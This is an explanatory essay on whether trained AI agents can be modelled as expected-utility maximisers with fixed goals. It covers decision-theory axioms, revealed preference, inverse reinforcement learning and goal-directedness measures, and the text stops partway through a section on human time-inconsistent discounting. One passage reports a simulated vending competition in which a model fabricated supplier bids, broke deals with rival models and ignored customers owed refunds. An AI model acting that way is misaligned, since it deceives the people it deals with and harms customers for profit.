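# Whether learned AI agents can be modelled as expected-utility maximisers with fixed goals

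## What it means to model an agent as an expected-utility maximiser

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome an action might have, weights each utility by the probability of that outcome, and takes the action with the highest weighted average. Economists use the theory to model investors and shoppers, and computer scientists adopted it to describe what an intelligent machine should do. Much theory about advanced AI also assumes that a sufficiently capable system will act on a single set of utilities that never changes. But today's AI systems get their behaviour from training, and nobody writes utilities into them. Whether the theory fits these systems depends partly on how its terms are defined and partly on experimental evidence.

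*Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, is a convenient test case. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius by the staff, ran a self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, and its instructions were to make a profit. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. After an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, it announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

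Claudius was plainly not maximising profit, but someone could still claim that it was maximising a utility function, perhaps one that put a great deal of weight on pleasing customers. The claim needs some definitions before anyone can check it.

### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

An agent prefers A to B when it ranks A above B, and is indifferent when it ranks them equally. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of Jill, who lists the things she might eat on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. She then numbers the rows in any way that increases up the page. Those numbers are a utility function, and they represent each item's place in her ranking. Hausman stresses that they do not measure pleasure or usefulness,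 and that Jill is not trying to accumulate them.

When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them is not enough to determine the best choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If a dry walk with the umbrella scores 5, a wet walk 0 and a dry walk without the umbrella 10, then taking it gives 5 for certain, while leaving it gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. If the same outcomes score 4, 2 and 8, their order is unchanged, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is better. The choice therefore depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and the theory needs a way to measure them.

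Lotteries supply one. A lottery, in this sense, is any list of outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of their utilities:

EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses holidays to illustrate how to derive utilities from preferences. Someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that gives her Cardiff if she wins and Amsterdam if she loses, and adjust the chance of winning until she is indifferent. If that happens at ¾, the lottery's expected utility is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75, so Bangkok's utility must also be 0.75. We can use these utilities to predict her other choices. A 60% chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam otherwise, has an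 expected utility of 0.45, while a 50% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.5. If she maximises expected utility, she will take the gamble on Cardiff.

Utility need not increase linearly with money. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023) describes a cautious agent that prefers $300,000 to an even chance of $1,000,000 or nothing, but prefers the gamble to $275,000. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $1,000,000 has a utility of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so this agent's utility reaches 0.5 somewhere between $275,000 and $300,000. A shopkeeper with a similar utility function could refuse a gamble that was profitable on average and still maximise expected utility. Such caution would not explain the soft drink case, where a margin of about $85 was readily available.

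### The four axioms and what they deliver

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences over lotteries fit this description. Four axioms pick them out.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some mixture of A and C, at the right probabilities, is exactly as good as B.
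- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent faces the same chance of some third thing C instead of either.

An agent that breaks transitivity is open to a money pump, a series of trades that it finds acceptable individually but that together are certain to leave it worse off. Continuity requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of death for a gain of ten dollars. People do this when they cross a road to pick up a dropped banknote, even though the requirement sounds wrong.

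The independence axiom has the best-known counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a version with 100 tickets, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing. Many of the same people choose the $2,500 lottery. The second problem differs from the first only in that 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under both options now pay nothing. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500), and the second requires the opposite. No utility function over sums of money fits both choices, so the axioms rule out a pair of choices that many people make.

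Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The proof, in the form Poole and Mackworth give it, generalises the holiday example. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability p such that the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility. Independence then allows each prize in a complicated lottery to be replaced by its equivalent gamble. Provided the agent does not care whether chance operates in one stage or two, the result is equivalent to a single gamble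 between the best and worst outcomes, in which the probability of the best outcome is the original lottery's expected utility.

The proof does not cover how the agent makes its choices. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* describes expected utility as a way of assessing the results of a decision procedure, and says rational agents merely act as if they maximise it. Hausman makes the same point about Jill, who takes the banana over the apple because she prefers it. It would be a mistake to give the banana's greater utility as a further reason for her choice.

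The theorem also takes probabilities as given, but a shopkeeper has to guess how many people will want soft drinks. In 1954, Leonard Savage removed this assumption with a longer list of axioms, under which an agent's choices determine both a probability function, which represents its beliefs, and a utility function, which represents its desires.

### Four claims that people run together

"Claudius maximises a utility function" could mean any of the following:

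- some utility function represents the choices it made;
- a function fitted to those choices predicts new ones;
- the model computes expected utilities internally and acts on the result;
- the function stays the same from week to week, from customer to customer and from one wording to another.

Representation is the weakest of these. If anything may count as an outcome, some utility function fits any behaviour, so representation rules nothing out. Prediction requires more, because an observer would have to fit the function to part of the behaviour, such as Claudius's first two weeks of prices and discounts, and then check it against the rest of the month. Hausman remarks that economics would be trivial if economists could say nothing about a choice except that the agent preferred it. Useful predictions come from connecting what people want with what they believe their actions will bring about.

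A table listing one choice for every situation could satisfy all four axioms without calculating expected utility, so neither consistent choices nor accurate predictions of them establish that a system performs this calculation internally. A program that does multiply utilities by probabilities may still choose inconsistently if its probability estimates shift with the phrasing of the question.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms constrain preferences only at a single moment, so an agent could reverse its ranking between Monday and Tuesday and still satisfy all four axioms on both days. Hausman lists stability over time and independence from context and framing among the assumptions that economists add to the axioms, mostly without saying so, and he thinks context independence is hardly defensible even as an idealisation. A utility function that stays the same across times, contexts and descriptions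 is a fixed goal function. Forecasts of what an AI system will do long after anyone last examined it depend on the assumption that its utility function is fixed in this way, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not support.

### What an agent says and what it picks

The discount codes also make it hard to say what counts as evidence of a preference. Claudius said it would stop offering them, which is a stated preference, but then kept offering them. That is a revealed preference, meaning what an agent chooses when it has to carry out the choice or live with it.

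Economists have usually inferred people's preferences from what they choose rather than what they say. Paul Samuelson showed in the 1930s and 1940s that if someone's purchases meet a consistency condition, an observer can build a complete and transitive ranking from them without asking about the person's state of mind. Some economists later defined preference as choice. Under that definition, an agent's preferences are automatically complete, because the agent always does something.

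Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the agent believes. Romeo takes poison although he could elope with Juliet, because he thinks she is dead, not because he prefers death to eloping. Similarly, Claudius might have turned down $100 for the soft drink because it cared little about profit, or because it never worked out what the drink would cost to buy. An observer who infers a utility function directly from the refusal assumes that the second explanation is false.

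### How the model became the standard picture of an agent

Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, traces expected utility theory to Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 answer to a gambling puzzle. In the puzzle, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. The average payout is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Bernoulli's answer was that people weigh the utility of the prizes rather than the sums of money. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Savage, gave the theory axioms, and economists adopted it as their main model of choice under risk.

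AI researchers also found expected-utility maximisation useful, because the same three steps apply to a chess program, a delivery robot and a medical adviser: define what counts as a good outcome, estimate the probabilities, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. A passage from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, reproduced in the reading notes *What is AI?* (2024), describes the field's "standard model" as an agent that pursues an objective its designers provide. Naudé quotes two AI researchers, Parkes and Wellman, who described the field's aim as building "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. He also quotes Marcus Hutter's view that every task requiring intelligence can be framed as maximising some expected utility.

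Much of this is normative, meaning that it concerns how an agent should choose. A descriptive theory concerns how agents do choose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a merely predictive use, in which the theory gets choices right without capturing the psychology behind them. Bad predictions about people therefore count against the descriptive and predictive uses but not the normative one. Poole and Mackworth accept that a rival account predicts human decisions better, but they adopt utility theory for artificial agents because a designer need not copy human habits. The theory also has critics as a standard of rationality. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, calls it the prevailing theory and lists challenges from infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion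 to risk.

Expected utility theory can serve as a standard for designers, but using it to predict how AI will behave requires a separate argument. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that AI safety researchers often grant that humans fall short of the theory but have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced AI will comply with it.

### Learned agents, rewards and utilities

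In the textbook picture, a designer supplies the agent's objective. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training, and it need not contain an objective that anyone wrote down. One kind is a reinforcement-learning policy, a function from what a system observes to what it does next, such as a program that plays Go or steers a robot. During training, a scoring rule gives the policy's actions a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

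Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it further, often with rewards based on human judgments of its answers. The model becomes an agent when software lets it act through tools and feeds the results back to it. For example, Claudius could search the web, use email, keep notes and set prices.

Reward and utility are different concepts, though writers on AI often treat them as one. Naudé, for example, lists reward functions, loss functions and objective functions as equivalents of utility functions. That is reasonable for the training algorithm, which does push a number up or down, but it does not follow for the agent that training produces. Reward is the score that shaped the agent's behaviour. A utility function for the finished agent summarises what its choices favour, and an observer has to establish it from those choices. The two might match or differ,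 or there might be no single function that summarises the choices.

Claudius was instructed to make a profit from the shop, but its developers had trained it to be a helpful assistant, not a shopkeeper. In its follow-up report, *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Anthropic suspected that this training caused many of the bad decisions, with the models treating customers as an obliging friend would. The later shop used newer models, better tools, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, although staff could still talk the agent into foolish deals. Because Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools together, the improvement does not show whether the agent had come to favour profit or was only better informed.

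An agent's test score is also different from a utility function. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a benchmark that puts an agent through a simulated year of running a vending business and scores only its final bank balance. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a run in which three models competed. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Opus 5 also fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. That looks far more like profit maximisation than anything Claudius did, but Andon Labs chose the balance as the measure. To credit Opus 5 with a utility function for money, an observer would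 need to know what else it gives up for money, at what rate, and whether that rate holds in other tasks.

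## When a utility function explains behaviour and when it only restates it

A robot arm that twitches according to a stored list of random numbers can be described as maximising a utility function, even though the effects of its movements have no influence on what it does next. An observer can treat the whole history of the episode, meaning everything the robot observed and did, as the outcome, and give the history that actually occurred a utility of 1 and every other history a utility of 0. The twitching is then optimal, because any other behaviour would have scored 0.

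The construction also works for a complete policy, which specifies an action for every history that might arise. At each step the observer awards 1 point if the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 if it does anything else. Over 100 steps the policy scores 100, and an agent that departs from it even once scores at most 99. (If episodes can end early, a departure might buy extra steps and so extra points. The observer then has to stop awarding points after the first departure.)

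The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not rule out a utility function that assigns 1 to the agent's actual history and 0 to every other, because ranking lotteries over histories by their expected utility under this function satisfies all four axioms. Money pumps do not rule it out either. An agent that pays a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to get the apple back ends up three cents poorer, but the history containing those trades may be the one with a utility of 1. Such a function can just as easily fit a hyperbolic discounter, who plans to wait for a larger sum but takes a smaller one when it is close.

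*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes legitimate use of a construction of this kind to prove that some reward function would make an agent behave as its user intends. The function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to the set of all histories in which it behaves acceptably. If that set is not empty, an optimal agent will stay inside it. Leike and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether a system could learn a suitable function from a reasonable amount of data. The construction does not explain the agent's behaviour, because the observer has to know what the agent does before writing the function down.

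Inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to recover a reward function from an agent's behaviour, has a related problem. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. They added a penalty that encourages the reward to be non-zero in only a few states (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). These are sensible choices by the modeller, but they provide no evidence about the agent. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that more varied observations can help. If an agent's objective also favours some randomness in its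 choices, observing it pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

The utility model therefore rules out any behaviour only if the observer restricts what counts as an outcome. Suppose outcomes consist of a robot's final position and its remaining battery charge, and that more charge is always better. A robot that drives in a circle ends up where it started with less charge than if it had stood still, so no utility function of this kind makes the drive optimal. Economists typically work this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an econometrician's model as "a set of falsifiable restrictions" on what an observer might see.

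But restricting what a utility function can depend on also limits which preferences it can represent. A function of final states, for example, cannot represent the preferences of someone who cares whether they kept a promise along the way. The axioms do not require an agent's preferences to concern only final states, so the case for assuming that they do has to come from facts about the agent, such as a training process that scored it on results.

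### Tests of a useful utility function

With outcomes restricted, a utility function can fail to fit an agent's behaviour, but it can also fit for uninteresting reasons. The obvious check is to use it to predict choices that the observer held out from the fit, and how much this shows depends heavily on which choices are held out. For Claudius, holding out a random tenth of its snack sales would be an easy test, because near-copies of those sales would remain in the fit. Fitting the function to snack sales and predicting what Claudius does with metal cubes would be a much harder test, and closer to what forecasters of AI behaviour need.

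A useful utility function also should not depend on details that leave the outcomes unchanged. If an observer reorders the options, rewords them or adds one that the agent never picks, the agent's choice should stay the same. A changed choice does not always count against the function, because an extra option can carry information (an ambitious dish on a menu suggests a competent kitchen). But if an observer preserves the function by making "listed first" part of the outcome, the function only restates the choice, as it can when utility is defined over whole histories.

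A utility function should also be compared with rival models. If a crude rule such as "grant whatever the last customer asked for" predicts Claudius's discounts as well as a utility function with twenty fitted weights, the weights add nothing.

Finally, a utility function should be short relative to the behaviour it describes. Listing an agent's choice between every pair of 100 outcomes takes 4,950 entries. A utility function needs only 100 numbers, which also cover every lottery over those outcomes. A function over whole histories offers no such saving, because it has to spell out the behaviour action by action. One commenter on the LessWrong essay *Agency is not a natural kind* argues that a utility function capturing a human's actual behaviour would be at least about as complex as the human genome, and would still have gaps and inconsistencies at the edges. That is a guess, but it suggests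 that even the simplest utility function that fits an agent's behaviour could be very complex.

### Noisy choices

Under the theory as stated so far, a single contrary choice refutes a utility function. That is too strict for people and language models, which may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Researchers who fit utilities to such choices, including those of language models, commonly use a noisy choice rule, in which the chance of choosing an option rises with its utility advantage. The logistic form of the rule is

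P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[u(A) − u(B)]))

where β controls how sharply the agent responds to utility. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and at very high β it almost always takes the better option. In the Gaussian form, each option's utility receives a normally distributed error every time the agent chooses, and the agent takes whichever option comes out ahead:

P(A over B) = Φ([u(A) − u(B)] / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors.

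Suppose an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. With β = 1, the logistic rule puts A one unit above B and B one unit above C. A is therefore two units above C, and the rule predicts that the agent will choose A over C 88% of the time. The Gaussian rule predicts 89%. The choice of rule hardly matters, and the agent's actual choices between A and C could show either prediction to be wrong.

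Now suppose the agent actually chooses C over A 73% of the time, so that its preferences run in a circle. The best-fitting utilities are then all equal, and the rule predicts an even split for every pair. A researcher who looks only at the fitted numbers will see an indifferent, erratic agent, because the model treats the circular preferences as noise. In fact, the agent has a regular pattern of choice that no utility function over A, B and C can capture.

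An agent that always picks the first option on the list can also look indifferent. If a researcher presents each pair equally often in both orders, every option wins half the time. Averaging over orders keeps the bias out of the estimated utilities, but it also hides the bias from anyone who reads only the estimates. Repeating each question with the options in the same order helps distinguish this agent from a noisy one, because only the noisy agent's answers will vary.

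### Budgets and Afriat's theorem

Economists also have an exact test with no noise term. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using it to evaluate AI systems, since it requires only the system's choices and no correct answers.

A hypothetical shopping agent has $12 a day to spend on drinks and snacks. On Monday a drink costs $1 and a snack $2, and the agent buys 2 drinks and 5 snacks. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys 5 drinks and 2 snacks. Tuesday's basket would have cost only $9 on Monday, so the agent could have bought it and had $3 left for more. If more is better, the agent must therefore rank Monday's basket strictly above Tuesday's. But Monday's basket would also have cost $9 on Tuesday, which implies the opposite ranking. No utility function that increases with quantity fits both days.

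The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one, including those that run through a longer chain of purchases. Basket X is revealed preferred to basket Y if the agent bought X when it could have afforded Y, or if a chain of such purchases links X to Y. In that case, GARP requires that X cost at least as much as Y at the prices when the agent bought Y. Afriat's theorem shows that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that increases with quantity makes every choice optimal. An agent can violate GARP because outcomes here are baskets of goods rather than whole histories.

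Suppose the agent had instead bought 6 drinks and 3 snacks on Monday, and 3 drinks and 6 snacks on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost $15 on the other day, so neither choice reveals anything about the other and the agent passes. Two utility functions that fit these choices are d × s and the smaller of d + 2s and 2d + s, where d is the number of drinks and s is the number of snacks. On Wednesday a drink costs $1 and a snack $3. The first function predicts that the agent will buy 6 drinks and 2 snacks, and the second that it will buy 12 drinks and no snacks. A pass guarantees that some utility function fits the agent's past choices, but the functions that fit may differ widely in what they predict it will do next.

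A pass also means little if the agent could not have failed given its budgets. If prices had been the same on both days, an agent that spent all its money could not have violated GARP, whatever it bought.

For agents that fail, economists often report the critical cost efficiency index, which is the largest fraction by which they can multiply the budgets in these comparisons and leave no contradiction. In the first example it is 0.75, because $9 is three quarters of $12. Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 despite a violation, if the agent chose one basket when another would have cost exactly the whole budget. Indices based on how much money an adversary could extract from the agent avoid that flaw, but they can jump when the agent's purchases change slightly.

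### The intentional stance and measures of goal-directedness

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of agency, too, people are justified in treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when this helps them predict its behaviour. He calls this taking the intentional stance. Another approach, which he calls the physical stance, is to predict the behaviour from the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup.

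*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the difference with a stone, a thermostat and a Go program. A desire to reach the ground would not explain why a stone falls along a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network in DeepMind's AlphaGo consists of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, so "it wants to win at Go" is by far the shorter description.

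Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They compare a weighted mixture of "agents", each pursuing some goal with occasional mistakes, with a weighted mixture of "devices", each following a rule from inputs to outputs. Starting from even odds, the probability that a system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent and device mixtures assign to the observed behaviour. If these are 0.02 and 0.005, the system is an agent with probability 0.8. In their test world, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The agents head for a balloon, while the devices react only to their last move and the cell in front of them. Some paths fit the device description better. Orseau and colleagues also let agents switch balloons partway through, and a system that does so rarely still counts as an agent. A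 high score is therefore compatible with a changing goal.

The answer depends on how the observer weights the hypotheses, and Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that under one weighting everything may look like an agent unless they add a correction. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues raise two further objections in *Discovering Agents* (2022). If a system has only a couple of possible behaviours, the description of what it does is already so short that referring to a goal cannot shorten it. And a method that considers only what a system actually does may mistake a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly for an agent trying to stop the water.

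Kenton and colleagues look instead at what the system would do if its actions had different effects. They place a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75% of the time. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The experimenter then changes the setup so the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts heading left, it counts as an agent. The rock does not count, because it would stay put however wide the pipe became.

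A typical reinforcement-learning policy is frozen once training ends and will not adapt to such a change. Under this test, Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the policy together with its training process as an agent, but generally not the policy alone. A language model that can read about the change and respond within the same conversation might qualify on its own. Passing the test shows that a system adapts, but not that its goals are fixed, because it could adapt in pursuit of different goals on different days.

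*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better the logistic choice rule, with a given utility function and the best-fitting β, predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. For example, suppose a mouse heads towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility function assigns +1 to getting it and −1 to missing it. The best-fitting rule also gives 80%, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids it gets the same score, because the score measures how systematically behaviour depends on the utility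 function, in either direction. If the observer does not know the utility function, the score is the highest one found across a class of utility functions.

In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that scores fell as they made the agent's actions more random. For a known utility function, scores also fell as they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. The triviality problem returns if utility can depend on the agent's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore exclude actions from the variables that utility can depend on, and they warn that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very informative.

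Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the measure using variations on the mouse example. If there is no cheese, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. This seems a mild objection, because a score of zero is reasonable when behaviour gives no evidence either way. Their point about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry, and these goals lead to the same behaviour in the maze but different behaviour in a grocery store. Adding a second mouse also makes the measure harder to compute, because each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the computation needed to work out their strategies grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

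Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that a goal-directedness score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) reaches a similar view, arguing that nearly any system with inputs and outputs can be described as goal-directed and that choosing among these descriptions requires outside commitments. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also accepts that a single system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. Modelling a system as an agent need not be arbitrary, however, because once an observer has fixed the outcomes and the rival models, which model predicts better is a matter of fact.

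Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate goals from ability by first measuring what an agent can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. This would help with ambiguous cases such as Claudius's refusal of $100 for a soft drink. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. Their aim is accountability, and a high score would not identify a utility function.

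A goal that predicts behaviour in one setting may also fail to predict it in another. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the situations where they measure it, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early action leads them into different surroundings. They suggest that a true goal would still predict an agent's behaviour after its environment changed, whereas a spurious one might have predicted well only because it happened to correlate with the true goal. They leave distinguishing the two to future work.

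## Human choices that change with the passing of time

A goal can fail to predict someone's behaviour even when only the date has changed. For example, a person decides on Sunday to start work early on Monday, but then stays in bed, although she has learned nothing new about the work or how tired she would be. A time-consistent person would have carried out the plan. Economists explain such inconsistency mainly by how people weigh the future against the present.

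A discount function f gives the weight a person puts on a benefit or cost that lies D days ahead, with f(0) = 1 for the present. If value is proportional to money, which is a reasonable simplification for small sums, a reward of A dollars after D days has a present value of

V = A · f(D)

In the standard economic model the function is exponential, f(D) = δ^D, where δ is a number slightly below 1. Each extra day of delay then reduces a reward's value by the same percentage, whether that day is tomorrow or a year away.

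### Why only exponential discounting keeps plans stable

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) considers someone who plans how to use up a fixed stock of goods over time and can reconsider the plan later. Strotz proved that when her discounting depends only on delay, she is certain to stick to her plan only if her discount function is exponential.

To see why, suppose she must choose between x in five days and y in six. Today she compares f(5)·x with f(6)·y. Five days later she compares x with f(1)·y. For the two comparisons to agree whatever x and y are, f(6)/f(5) must equal f(1). The same holds for every other pair of neighbouring days, so each extra day must multiply the weight by f(1), which gives the exponential form f(D) = f(1)^D. Conversely, when an exponential discounter gets closer to a set of rewards, all their weights grow by the same factor,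 so her ranking stays the same.

The condition that discounting depends only on delay matters because weights tied to calendar dates cannot upset a person's plans. Strotz gives the example of champagne on 26 September, which he might value highly because the date is close or because it is his birthday. A weight based on the birthday will not change as the day approaches. In *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, Rasmusen (2008) makes the same point about a parent who plans for a daughter's future, using a discount rate of 10% a year up to 2015 and 5% after that. The parent's plans are consistent because each rate belongs to particular calendar years. They would become inconsistent if, each year, the parent applied the 10% rate to the next seven years and the 5% rate to the years after those.

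### A reversal, step by step

Psychologists often describe people's choices with a hyperbolic function, which falls steeply over short delays and gently over long ones:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Suppose a person with k = 0.03 a day can have $50 today or $60 in 10 days. The $50 is worth 50 to her and the $60 is worth 60/1.3 = 46.2, so she takes the $50. If both payments are delayed by 60 days, the $50 is worth 50/2.8 = 17.9 and the $60 is worth 60/3.1 = 19.4, so she prefers to wait for the $60. Her choice changes because the larger payment is 20% bigger, while the extra 10 days increase the denominator by 30% in the first case but by only 11% in the second.

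If she goes on discounting by the same formula, her preference will switch back when the $50 is about 17 days away. A trader could profit from this by charging her a dollar today to exchange $50 in 60 days for $60 in 70 days, then another dollar 60 days later to reverse the exchange. She would end up with her original $50, having paid two dollars. An exponential discounter would not make both trades, because adding 60 days multiplies the value of each payment by δ^60 and so does not change which one she prefers.

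### Present bias, and whether people see it coming

Economists more often use a simpler function called quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting. It gives the present a weight of 1 and later periods weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Rasmusen traces it to Phelps and Pollak's 1968 model of how people weigh future generations, which David Laibson applied to a single person's choices in 1997. Discounting is exponential if β is 1. A β below 1 reduces the value of everything in the future by the same extra proportion, which makes the person present-biased.

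Suppose β = 0.8 and δ = 1, and a chore takes 10 units of effort on the day she does it and brings 12 units of benefit the day after. Doing it today has a value of −10 + 0.8 × 12 = −0.4, so she puts it off. Doing it tomorrow has a value of 0.8 × (−10 + 12) = 1.6, so she plans to do it then. The next day she makes the same calculation and puts it off again.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses a gym membership to show that what such a person does also depends on what she expects of herself. The rewards are −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising in the next period, and 30 for the benefit in the period after that. With hyperbolic weights of 1, ½ and ⅓, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is more than the 0 she gets by going home. But once she has bought the membership, exercising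 is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and she would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it, because she does not foresee this change. A sophisticated person foresees it and does not buy the membership. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises anyway, because she sticks to the preferences she had at the start.

Strotz thought that people who foresee their own reversals have two options. They can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, as the sophisticated person does when she goes straight home. Or they can bind themselves in advance, like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz himself took his academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner.

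### Experiments with money and with work

The psychologist George Ainslie did early experiments on such reversals with pigeons in the 1970s. The birds usually pecked a key that gave them a little food at once, although waiting would have brought more. A few learned to peck a different key beforehand, which only stopped the tempting one from appearing. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need later to make up for not receiving $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. These answers imply continuously compounded annual rates of about 345%, 120% and 19%, so people were far more impatient over the short delay.

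Thaler's payments were hypothetical, and he doubted that anyone would believe a promise of real money in five years. Real payments are also hard to interpret, because people can borrow and save. Someone who takes $50 today need not spend it today, and her choice may depend more on her bank's interest rate than on her impatience.

To avoid this problem, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, had people choose when to do tedious work. They recruited 102 participants at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks and promised $100 at the end to those who finished. The work was transcribing blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in the game Tetris. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates. Doing one task fewer in week 2 could add half a task or one and a half tasks to week 3, depending on the rate. In week 2,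 with the work now due, they divided the same tasks again. A random draw then determined which of their decisions they had to carry out.

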